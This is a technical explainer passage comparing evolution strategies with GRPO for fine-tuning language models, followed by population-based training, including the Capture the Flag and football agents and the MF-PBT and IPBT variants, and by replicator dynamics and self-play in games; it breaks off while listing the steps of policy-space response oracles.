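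A separate 500-step run tested the formula with no numbers fitted to the data. The predicted growth in squared distance was 75.4 per step, and the actual growth was 72.7. For Llama-3.2-3B, the prediction was 60.2 and the result was 61.7.

The formula assumes that no parameter affects the task, so it would give the same distance if the rewards were random numbers. Its accuracy therefore shows that the update is almost entirely noise, but doesn't explain how the model learned. Because the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average step, which is the part that follows the gradient, can't be longer than α. Over 100 steps, this part adds up to at most 0.075, less than a thousandth of the total distance. It was still enough to raise Countdown accuracy from 20.5% to about 75%, because the noise was mostly in directions that hardly affect Countdown.

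This also explains the other measurements. Gradient descent doesn't move in directions where the reward is flat, while ES drifts randomly in them throughout training. The two updates are nearly perpendicular because almost all of the ES update lies in these directions. The blended models perform well because mixing the parameters mainly removes part of this noise.

As with the single-mutant lineages, ES follows the gradient on average, but any one run is mostly noise. GRPO only approximates pure gradient descent, because it has sampling noise and its optimizer rescales each parameter's step. Its update may therefore also contain movement that the task doesn't need.

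### Whether the drift causes forgetting

Weight changes that don't affect performance on Countdown may still affect other tasks. Abdi and colleagues report that evolution strategies make models forget earlier abilities, which they attribute to the method's larger and denser updates.

Hoy and colleagues found partial support for this. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, after each of the four tasks. After Countdown, ES and GRPO both scored 77.0%, down from 77.5%. ES then fell to 76.2%, 74.6% and 73.8%, ending 3.7 points below the starting score, while GRPO finished at 78.3%, 0.8 points above it. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

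The models also differed in how well they retained their performance on the first task, Countdown. By the end of the sequence, ES had dropped from 74.5% to 64.9%, although this varied widely between seeds, while GRPO had gone from 69.2% to 70.5%. The gap was larger in a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, where ES fell from 37.4% to 20.3% and GRPO rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

Ba and colleagues argue that large updates don't necessarily cause forgetting. Abdi and colleagues' evidence that they do came from one model, one training task with a small training set, and one held-out benchmark, so Ba and colleagues object that the model may have overfitted. They trained three models of similar or larger size on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other tasks. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but in their results, average accuracy on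 the other tasks changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points under ES. GRPO did slightly better, at +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points, but neither method caused anything like catastrophic forgetting.

These findings are compatible, since Ba and colleagues trained on one task, and Hoy and colleagues also found no difference on MMLU after the first task. The gap appeared as training continued, as we would expect if other abilities suffer only after a certain amount of random movement. Ba and colleagues caution that ES may preserve abilities unevenly across repeated updates.

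According to the random-walk formula, using four times as many copies would halve the distance but require four times as much computation per step. Halving α and doubling the number of steps would shorten the distance by 29% and keep the maximum progress the same. Neither change would stop the walk, because nothing pulls an irrelevant parameter back to its original value.

Researchers can also discard most of the update after training. Ba and colleagues reset every parameter that had changed by 0.0015 or less. This undid 78% to 93% of the changes, depending on the model, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. Park and colleagues also traced most of their improvement to a small set of large changes.

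However, the large changes that survived the cut could mostly be the tail of the random walk, even if keeping them preserves what the model learned. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they make up 7.5% of all changes and account for 64% of the distance. If all the changes were drawn from one normal distribution, the largest 7.5% would account for 61%.

### One correct answer or many attempts

Pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, may not show differences in how varied the answers are. Pass@32 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. Ba and colleagues use it to measure reasoning coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given enough attempts. In the table, the first three models were trained on GSM8K, and their scores are averages over six tasks. The last model was trained on harder mathematics, and its scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

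| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pass@1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | Pass@32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | Pass@32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Pass@1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

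GRPO gives the better single answer in every row, while ES gives the better result over 32 attempts. For the three models trained on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the untrained model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES did so in 5. GRPO also made Qwen2.5-1.5B's choice of tokens much less varied during training, but ES did not. The plain policy gradient also tends to reduce variety in the forager, because it gives a larger boost to the more common of two equally good routes.

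One reason for the difference may be that ES changed the models' behaviour less. On GSM8K itself, ES raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's Pass@1 by 2.9 points, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. But weaker training can't explain why ES-trained models often outperformed the untrained ones on Pass@32.

Ba and colleagues base their explanation on the variety within the population. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, one attempt from each succeeds at least once in 91% of cases, while two attempts from a single model with a 50% success rate succeed at least once in 75%. Varied copies are therefore more likely to find a correct answer than identical ones with the same average success rate. However, ES keeps only the central model, and the proof that this model also improves assumes that it inherits most of the population's advantage.

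Pass@32 is also a poor measure of reasoning on multiple-choice tests. GPQA, one of the six tasks, consists of four-option science questions, and random guessing would find the right option within 32 attempts 99.99% of the time. A model can therefore raise its score just by varying its answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA accounts for almost half of ES's gain over the untrained model.

Countdown is a better test because guessing rarely helps. ES improved on all three untrained models by 2 to 4 points at Pass@32, but beat GRPO for only two of them. The evidence that ES keeps answers more varied is therefore stronger than the evidence that it broadens reasoning.

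Training with one method and then the other gives further trade-offs between Pass@1 and Pass@32. For the model trained on harder mathematics, ES followed by GRPO reached 52.3% on Pass@1 and 79.2% on Pass@32, close to or above the best result from either method alone. But the same order lowered Llama-3.2-3B's Pass@32 to 76.5%, below GRPO alone.

### Cheaper copies

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, and ordinary ES needs a noise matrix of the same size for each copy of the model. A GPU then spends much of its time moving these matrices through memory instead of calculating with them.

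EGGROLL is the name of the method described earlier, in which Sarkar and colleagues build each noise matrix from two thin ones. If the model's own matrix is *W* and the thin ones are *A* and *B*, with *r* columns each, the copy's output for an input *x* is

$$\Big(W+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}\Big)x = Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A\,(B^{\top}x)$$

All the copies share *W*, so the processor can calculate *Wx* for many of them in one batch and then add each copy's small correction, without building the full noise matrix. For large populations and models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and up to 91% as fast as generating answers without training. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the error from using thin matrices shrinks in proportion to 1/*r*, and that even *r* = 1 gives the ordinary ES gradient in the limit of a very large network.

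Copies that take less compute could also reduce drift. Hoy and colleagues had each of 30 copies answer 200 prompts, so one step took 6,000 answers. EGGROLL makes it practical to use a different copy for every answer. Using 6,000 copies would shorten the distance after 100 steps from 87 to about 6, according to the random-walk formula. But each copy's score would then depend on a single prompt, which would also weaken the useful part of the step.

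Small populations may work only because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch required large populations, and they used up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. Their model used only 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradient training difficult. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained with gradients. The two models had different architectures, so this doesn't show that ES is the better method.

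### Agents that use tools over many steps

An agent built on a language model may search, run code and read the results many times before it earns a reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that credit assignment becomes harder as these interactions get longer, if the reward comes only at the end. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) argues that ES is better for long tasks because it credits the parameters for the whole episode. The earlier variance formulas support this in principle, since the noise in the ES estimate doesn't grow with the number of actions. But policy-gradient methods can extract signals for individual steps, for instance by comparing actions taken in similar states, and ES doesn't use that information.

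*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen3.5-4B with a search tool and a Python interpreter. The table shows accuracy on held-out mathematics problems and estimated computing time.

| Method | Training steps | GPU-hours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | 16 | 78.6 | 91.5 |
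| ES | 16 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| ES | 112 | 480.6 | 91.7 |
| CoPES | 16 | 68.7 | 88.0 |

ES eventually matched GRPO but took six times as long. It used less memory because it doesn't have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. With contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, ES ran on a single processor with 24 GB of memory, while the smallest tested setup that could run GRPO had eight processors with 48 GB each.

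Wang and colleagues' method, CoPES, randomly divides the parameters into four groups at each step. Each copy changes only one group, with noise twice as large, and CoPES then combines the four updates. CoPES achieved 92% of GRPO's gain in the same 16 steps, compared with 67% for ordinary ES.

Part of this improvement comes from taking larger steps. With four groups, CoPES roughly doubles the length of both the useful and the random parts of the update. When Wang and colleagues instead doubled the learning rate of ordinary ES, its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78.9% to 85.6%, compared with 88.3% for CoPES. The sixfold difference in time may therefore be partly due to ordinary ES using too low a learning rate.

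These tasks are also short for a test of long-term credit assignment. The agent could make at most three searches and five calls to Python per mathematics problem. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, ordinary ES trailed GRPO on all three benchmarks, by up to 5 points in accuracy, although it was trained for the same number of steps rather than until it stopped improving.

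It is still an open question whether ES overtakes policy gradients on tasks that take hundreds or thousands of actions. A fair test would vary the length of the task while holding computing time fixed, and would let the policy-gradient method use intermediate signals where they exist. Neither method can learn from a group of attempts that all fail, so rare success is a problem for both. Longer training on a changing series of tasks would show whether the random drift eventually damages skills that the current reward doesn't test, such as using a particular tool.

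## Population-based training, in which better learners are copied over worse ones

Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones. Unlike evolution strategies, PBT trains each network with ordinary gradient updates and mutates only the settings that control its learning.

Researchers call these settings hyperparameters. They include the learning rate and the entropy cost, which sets how strongly training rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. A common way to choose them is random search, which trains many learners from start to finish with random settings and keeps the best one. The settings never change during a run, and clearly failing learners still use computing time. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed PBT to avoid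 both problems.

### One round of copying

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the algorithm worked as follows.

1. Start a population of learners with random parameters and random settings.
2. Train each one by gradient for 1 to 10 million steps, using its own settings.
3. Score each learner by its average return over its last ten episodes.
4. If a learner is in the bottom 20%, pick one from the top 20% at random and copy its parameters and settings over the weaker learner's.
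5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Return to step 2.

The learners don't have to wait for one another, because each can read the others' latest scores and parameters from shared storage. With enough processors, training the whole population takes about as long as training a single learner.

In this example of copying, which uses invented numbers, ten foragers are learning to find food in a maze. Each has its own learning rate and its own reward bonus for entering a cell for the first time in an episode. After a million steps, foragers 1 to 10 average 3.9, 3.6, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8, 2.7, 2.5, 2.2, 1.4 and 1.1 units of food. Foragers 9 and 10 are in the bottom 20%. Forager 2 is drawn to replace forager 9, and forager 1 is drawn to replace forager 10.

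| | Forager 1 | Forager 10 before | Forager 10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | its own | its own | forager 1's |
| Learning rate | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 |
| Bonus per new cell | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Average food | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Selection alone raises the population's average from 2.63 to 3.13 units. The new settings have no effect yet, because foragers 1 and 10 now have the same network and so behave identically. They diverge over the next million steps. If forager 10 reaches 4.3 units and forager 1 only 4.1, the higher learning rate and smaller bonus are more likely to spread. If the change was bad, it does not harm forager 1, but forager 10 falls behind and the program eventually overwrites it.

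### What selection can tune and the gradient can't

The policy gradient can't adjust the learning rate, because a network's current return depends on its parameters and not on the size of its next update. The derivative of return with respect to the learning rate is therefore zero. (Meta-gradient methods get around this by differentiating through the updates themselves.)

The gradient increases a total that includes the bonus. If it could also adjust the bonus, the easiest way to increase that total would be to make the bonus larger, without finding any more food. Selection avoids this problem because it ranks the foragers by food alone. The score used for selection can be any measurable quantity, whether or not it has a gradient.

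Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two learners and two parameters, *x* and *y*. The true score is 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²), but each learner can only follow the gradient of 1.2 − (*h*₁*x*² + *h*₂*y*²), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are settings. Both start at *x* = *y* = 0.9. A learner with settings of 1 and 0 reduces *x* to zero but never changes *y*, so its score stops at 0.39, as does that of a learner with the opposite settings. When the weaker learner copied the stronger one's solution every four steps and slightly altered its own settings, the pair reached the maximum of 1.2, and most of the improvement came from copying.

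### The first results

The 2017 experiments compared PBT with random search, using the same number of learners and training steps. In DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D tasks, many of them mazes, 40 learners trained with UNREAL, a policy-gradient agent that also learns from extra prediction and control tasks. Averaged over 15 levels, the best agent reached 93% of human performance with random search and 106% with PBT. In six StarCraft II mini-games, which are short tasks from a strategy game, PBT adjusted only the learning rate of 30 agents. The average was 36% of human performance with random search and 39% with PBT.

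PBT's gains varied between maze levels. On one level, the score rose from 114 to 149 as PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience over which the network learned to use its memory. On three others, PBT scored the same as random search or slightly lower. Holding PBT's final settings fixed for a whole run gave worse results than letting them change, which suggests that PBT's benefit came partly from changing the settings during training.

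A further test used populations of 20 on four levels and removed half of the copying.

| Level | Random search | Copy settings only | Copy parameters only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT performed best on three of the four levels. Copying only the settings did worse than random search on three levels, perhaps because settings that suit one network at its stage of learning may not suit another.

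### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known use of PBT, which was to train agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. Each agent saw only its own 84-by-84-pixel view and chose among 540 combined movements 15 times a second. Most maps were newly generated for each game.

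Thirty agents trained together, with 1,920 games running in parallel. Each game had four players from the population, chosen with a preference for similar skill. Separate programs used the players' experience to update their networks. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, or roughly four years of continuous play.

Winning is a poor reward for learning individual actions. An agent makes 4,500 decisions before it knows the result, and training discounted future rewards by 1% per decision. A win worth 1 at the end of the game is therefore worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the start. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own internal reward for each event, and training worked at two levels:

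$$\text{learning:}\;\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{selection:}\;\max_{w,\,\phi}\; P(\text{win})$$

ρ_t stands for the event at step *t*, *w*(ρ_t) for the agent's internal reward for it, and γ for the discount factor of 0.99. The symbol φ covers the other settings, such as the learning rate. The gradient adjusted the network parameters θ to earn more internal reward, while selection adjusted the internal rewards to win more games.

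The program periodically compared two agents and estimated how often a team of one would beat a team of the other, using Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts differences in rating into chances of winning. The threshold for copying was 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 points per player, since a team's rating was the sum of its players' ratings. When the threshold was met, the weaker agent copied the better one's network, internal rewards and settings. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

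Selection tuned only how much each event mattered, not whether it was good or bad. The researchers gave every event a positive or negative sign at the start, and a change of 20% can't reverse a sign. Early in training, the agents' internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agents also defended their home base more towards the end of training.

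#### Results against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in tournaments on maps that neither they nor the agents had seen. On average, teams of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A human beat a pair of agents only when teamed with another agent, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time.

The agents had some physical advantages. They fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48%. But humans had a sharper image and finer control. Jaderberg and colleagues also discarded some of the agents' successful tags to bring their accuracy down to a human level. The agents still won more often than humans did, so better aim accounts for only part of their advantage.

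Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they won consistently after six hours of practice by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating routes that avoided the agents. But when the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours in total.

#### Removing parts of the system

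An agent that played against copies of itself and was rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. When rewarded with the game's standard points, it learned but levelled off below strong human players. Exact figures for the other versions come from fetch, a navigation test in which two copies of an agent collect flags without opponents. The agents had not trained on this task.

| Agent | Added to the version above | Flags per match |
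|---|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | | 9 |
| PBT, standard points | a population and selection | 14 |
| PBT, tuned internal rewards | internal rewards tuned by selection | 23 |
| Full agent | memory working at two speeds | 37 |

Scripted bots collected 14 flags. Tuning the internal rewards added 9 flags and the new memory design added 14, so the network's structure mattered at least as much as selection on this test. The gain from 9 to 14 combines two changes, because a population supplies varied teammates and opponents as well as candidates for copying. Performance on Fetch is also weak evidence about tagging or defence, since the test has no opponents.

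### Learning to pass a ball

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to a population of 32 agents playing simulated two-a-side football. Besides rewards for scoring and conceding, each agent received rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Selection tuned each reward's weight and its discount factor, which determines how far ahead the agent looks for that reward.

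As training continued, selection reduced the weight on the reward for running to the ball and shortened its horizon, while lengthening the horizon for scoring. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero at first and recovered later, so agents concentrated on attack before they learned to defend. No reward was specifically for passing. In a test with an open teammate on either the left or the right, successful passes per hundred episodes rose from 0 early in training to 76 much later on the left, and from 31 to 56 on the right. Agents trained with selection improved faster than those trained without it, but they learned to pass through gradient updates.

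### Short-term gains

PBT compares learners after each training interval, so it can reject settings that would have been better in the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lowering the learning rate adds 3 points in the first interval and nothing afterwards, while keeping it high adds 1 point in every interval. Learners with the low rate score higher after one interval, so selection favors them. The high rate would have been ahead by 2 points after five intervals, but by then PBT may have overwritten every learner that had it.

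This pattern is realistic because a high learning rate makes a network jump around near a good solution, and lowering the rate settles it at once. But a low rate also makes it harder for the network to leave that solution for a better one. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, call the resulting spiral of falling learning rates hyperparameter collapse. They compared PBT with random search on simulated robots, using 32 agents and selecting every million steps. The table also includes their own variant, MF-PBT, and gives the best agent's typical score over seven runs.

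| Task | Random search, 50M steps | PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B steps | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT roughly matched or beat random search on four of the tasks after 50 million steps, but was behind on four after a billion. On Walker2D, it gained almost nothing in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. Humanoid has solutions, such as running on one leg, that earn a good reward but are hard to leave because most small changes make the robot do much worse.

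PB2, a variant that uses earlier results to predict good settings instead of altering them at random, also fell behind random search in the long run.

### Loss of variety

Copying also removes lineages. When Jaderberg and colleagues traced the family trees of two of their 2017 populations, all the final learners in each descended from a single starting learner. Some of the other lineages survived for a long time before dying out, so the population did explore alternatives.

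All the learners would eventually descend from a single ancestor even if none were better than the others. Suppose the scores of 32 learners are pure luck, and at each selection the bottom eight copy randomly chosen members of the top eight. Any two learners then have their most recent common ancestor about 43 selections back, on average. A billion-step run with a selection every million steps has 1,000 selections, more than enough for one lineage to replace all the others by chance.

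Doulazmi and colleagues isolated the effect of copying network parameters by giving every agent the same fixed settings. On some tasks PBT still did worse than 32 agents that never copied one another, so loss of variety alone can do harm. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying with fixed settings helped because it spread the results of lucky runs. PBT did worse on these two tasks when it also tuned the settings.

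Larger populations lose variety more slowly. In the 2017 experiments on Atari games, PBT with ten learners scored below random search on two of four games, but with 80 learners it scored higher on all four. Another option is to copy less often. To preserve variety, Liu and colleagues made each football agent wait after a copying event before it could change again or be copied.

### Selecting at several frequencies

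Longer intervals make it possible to select for lasting progress, but they also leave poor learners running for longer. MF-PBT therefore uses both short and long intervals. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. At each selection, a group copies its top quarter over its bottom quarter as usual. Better agents from other groups can replace those in its third quarter.

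When an agent is replaced with a copy of one from a slower group, it takes both the parameters and the settings, which can rescue a fast group from a dead end. If the copy comes from a faster group, the agent takes only the parameters and uses the settings of the best agent in its own group. Otherwise, a learning rate that had collapsed because that brought quick gains could spread to the slow groups. Performance fell when Doulazmi and colleagues let settings spread in both directions, and also when they stopped exchange between the groups.

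MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks after both 50 million and a billion steps. But much of the original algorithm's trouble came from its very short interval, only 0.1% of the billion-step run. With longer intervals, ordinary PBT usually beat random search too. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, and the main advantage of MF-PBT is that nobody has to know it in advance. Doulazmi and colleagues also say that MF-PBT will always do at least as well as its best group. Their experiments support this on the tasks they tried, but nothing guarantees it elsewhere.

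An earlier remedy, FIRE PBT (2021), also used several groups but tried to predict long-term success from how fast a separate evaluating agent improved. Doulazmi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it had no public code and its description lacked important details.

### Restarting with longer intervals

A small population is difficult to split into groups, since dividing eight agents into four groups would leave only two in each. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) instead keeps one population and changes the interval between selections over time. Its method, IPBT, first selects after every 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, it restarts with the interval doubled. It counts progress as stalled if the smoothed score stops rising, or if it has risen by less than one standard deviation of the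 run's scores over a set number of intervals.

A restart keeps some of what the networks have learned. IPBT copies the best networks over the others, shrinks their parameters to a fifth of their size and adds random noise, which lets them move away from their old solution. It gives half of the population new parameters in case the old ones can no longer be improved. A statistical model uses the results of earlier restarts to choose new starting settings for half of the population, and the other half gets random settings.

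Chebykin and colleagues tested IPBT on four simulated robots and four image-classification tasks, with eight learners and eight repeats. It clearly outperformed five earlier PBT variants with untuned intervals. They then ran each variant with four intervals and kept the best for each task. IPBT still beat four of the five while using a quarter of the computation. The fifth, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the interval constant across restarts made IPBT much worse, which again suggests the interval is a large part of the problem.

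The comparison did not include MF-PBT, so it is unclear which method is better for populations large enough to divide. Both methods still select learners by the scores they have already reached, so neither can favour a setting whose benefits appear only after the longest interval.

### Cost and later use

A PBT population of eight can finish as quickly as a single full training run, but it uses about as much computation as eight. When the networks are small, one accelerator (a chip such as a GPU) can handle many of them together, because a single small network leaves most of the chip idle. In *Fast Population-Based Reinforcement Learning on a Single Machine*, Flajolet, Bizon Monroc and colleagues (2022) combined the calculations for a whole population in this way. For populations above 15, this made network updates at least four times as fast as updating the agents one after another with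 a standard PyTorch program, on all but one of the accelerators they tested. The gain would be much smaller for large networks or for worlds that are slow to simulate.

Researchers have continued to use PBT for agents. Doulazmi and colleagues cite an Atari agent from 2020, simulated humanoid footballers from 2022 and a 2025 system that learned through self-play. The footballers trained in a physically simulated 3D world, but these three cases don't show how common population selection is among recent agents trained across many 3D worlds.

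## Training against a population of opponents

In Capture the Flag, the population supplied both opponents and agents to copy, so an agent's chance of winning depended on what the other agents had learned. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness, because a variant's success depends on which other variants are present and how common they are. The match between selection and gradient ascent required fitness to be a fixed function of an agent's parameters, but here fitness changed as the other agents learned.

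Suppose routes A, B and C produce 7, 14 and 28 units of food a day, and the foragers on each route share its food equally. With seven foragers per route, each one eats 1, 2 or 4 units, as before. Copying in proportion to food again gives 3 foragers on route A, 6 on B and 12 on C. Each forager now eats 2.33 units, so selection stops. The average was also 2.33 at the start, whereas the same change in the population raised it to 3 when the foragers didn't share.

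Selection can therefore change a population without improving its average reward. In this example, the population eventually stops changing because crowding makes a popular route worse, but in other games it keeps changing indefinitely.

A common shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply an ordinary single-agent method. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct while the other agents are frozen, but not when all the agents are learning at once. Each agent then improves against opponents that are also changing.

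### Rock-paper-scissors

In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, half the members always play rock, 30% always play paper and 20% always play scissors. They meet at random, and a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each move's average reward is the share of the move it beats minus the share of the move that beats it. For rock, that is the share of scissors minus the share of paper.

| Strategy | Share | Average reward | Rate of change of share |
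|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

The population's average reward is always zero, since every win is someone else's loss. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share therefore grows at a rate equal to that strategy's reward. Writing *r*, *p* and *s* for the three shares and adding the rates gives

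$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(r\,p\,s) = (s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r) = 0$$

The product of the shares stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. At equilibrium, with one third of the population playing each strategy, the product is 1/27, or about 0.037, so the population cycles around the equilibrium without ever reaching it. Paper spreads when rock is common, scissors spreads when paper is common, and rock spreads when scissors is common. Each share swings between about 18% and 52%, and one cycle takes about 11.4 units of time.

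The shares averaged over a lap still equal the equilibrium. The logarithm of rock's share ends each lap where it started, so its rate of change, *s* − *p*, must average zero. The same reasoning for paper shows that *r* − *s* averages zero. All three shares therefore average one third. But this doesn't help an agent that has to play the current population. At the start, for example, a paper player wins 0.3 points per game on average.

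### Finite steps

The circle is exact only in continuous time. A step of exponential copying multiplies each share by *e* to the power of α times its reward, and then divides all three by their sum, *Z*. Since the three rewards add up to zero, the multipliers cancel in the product of the shares, which changes only because of the division:

$$r'p's' = \frac{r\,p\,s}{Z^3}$$

The average reward is zero and the exponential curves upward, so *Z* is greater than 1 everywhere except at equilibrium. The product therefore shrinks with every step, and the population spirals outward. With α = 1, one step moves the shares to 0.443, 0.397 and 0.160 and lowers the product to 0.0282. With α = 0.1, the product falls only to 0.02998. Smaller steps slow the spiral roughly in proportion to α but don't stop it.

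Nearer the edge, one strategy at a time makes up almost the whole population. In a finite population, a rare strategy may then disappear. Without scissors, paper beats rock and takes over, and copying alone can't bring scissors back.

*Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (2009) proves that a family of randomised learning rules follows replicator-type equations as the step size shrinks to zero, even in games with many players. In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation circles the equilibrium, so a smaller step size only keeps the players' strategies closer to that circular path.

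### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of newcomers. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the average reward for playing *x* against *y*. Strategy *x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *y*, one of these conditions holds:

- *u*(*x*, *x*) > *u*(*y*, *x*), so the newcomers do worse against the majority.
- *u*(*x*, *x*) = *u*(*y*, *x*) and *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*y*, *y*), so the newcomers do equally well against the majority but worse against one another.

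In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0.1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3.1 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores 0.1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defection is evolutionarily stable, although everyone would score higher if all cooperated. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) uses this game to illustrate the replicator equation, under which the whole population ends up defecting.

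The balanced mix in rock-paper-scissors fails the test. When it plays against any strategy, both sides earn zero on average, so both conditions result in ties. The mix is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Feedback Linearization for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) describes Nash equilibria as typically neutrally stable under the replicator equation and proposes an added control term that forces convergence. This description fits rock-paper-scissors but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the dynamics converge to the equilibrium without the added term.

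Small changes to the rewards can also stop the circling. If a win is worth 2 and a loss still costs 1, the balanced mix earns an average of 1/3 against rock, while rock earns 0 against itself. The mix likewise earns more against any other newcomer than that newcomer earns against itself, so the mix becomes evolutionarily stable. The product of the shares now grows (by 7% per unit of time at the starting shares), and the population spirals in toward the balanced mix.

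Bernasconi and colleagues extended this kind of result to policy gradients in 2025. They proved that evolutionarily stable strategies are asymptotically stable under the softmax policy gradient in symmetric games, according to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026). This means that a policy that starts close enough to such a strategy converges to it. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) proves a similar result for a rule with finite steps, which multiplies each strategy's share by one plus a small multiple of the strategy's reward.

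The plain gradient therefore still converges from near an evolutionarily stable strategy, despite its distorted speeds. The theorem doesn't cover policies that start far away or games that have no such strategy. It also doesn't imply that the result is desirable, since defection can be an evolutionarily stable strategy.

### Playing against past selves

In self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version. This provides an opponent of the right difficulty throughout training, but the agent can also cycle through the same strategies without making lasting progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always learns the best reply to its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time.

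Fictitious self-play instead trains each new version against all earlier ones, chosen with equal probability, so a strategy can't win just by beating the latest version. If the first version plays rock, the best reply is paper. Against one version that plays rock and one that plays paper, the best reply is paper again, and scissors becomes equally good only once two versions play paper. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all the versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. The latest version alone may still be easy to beat, so a designer who wants the equilibrium has to keep the whole mixture.

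Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture more deliberately.

1. Start with a small set of policies.
2. Let every pair play, and record the average results in a table.
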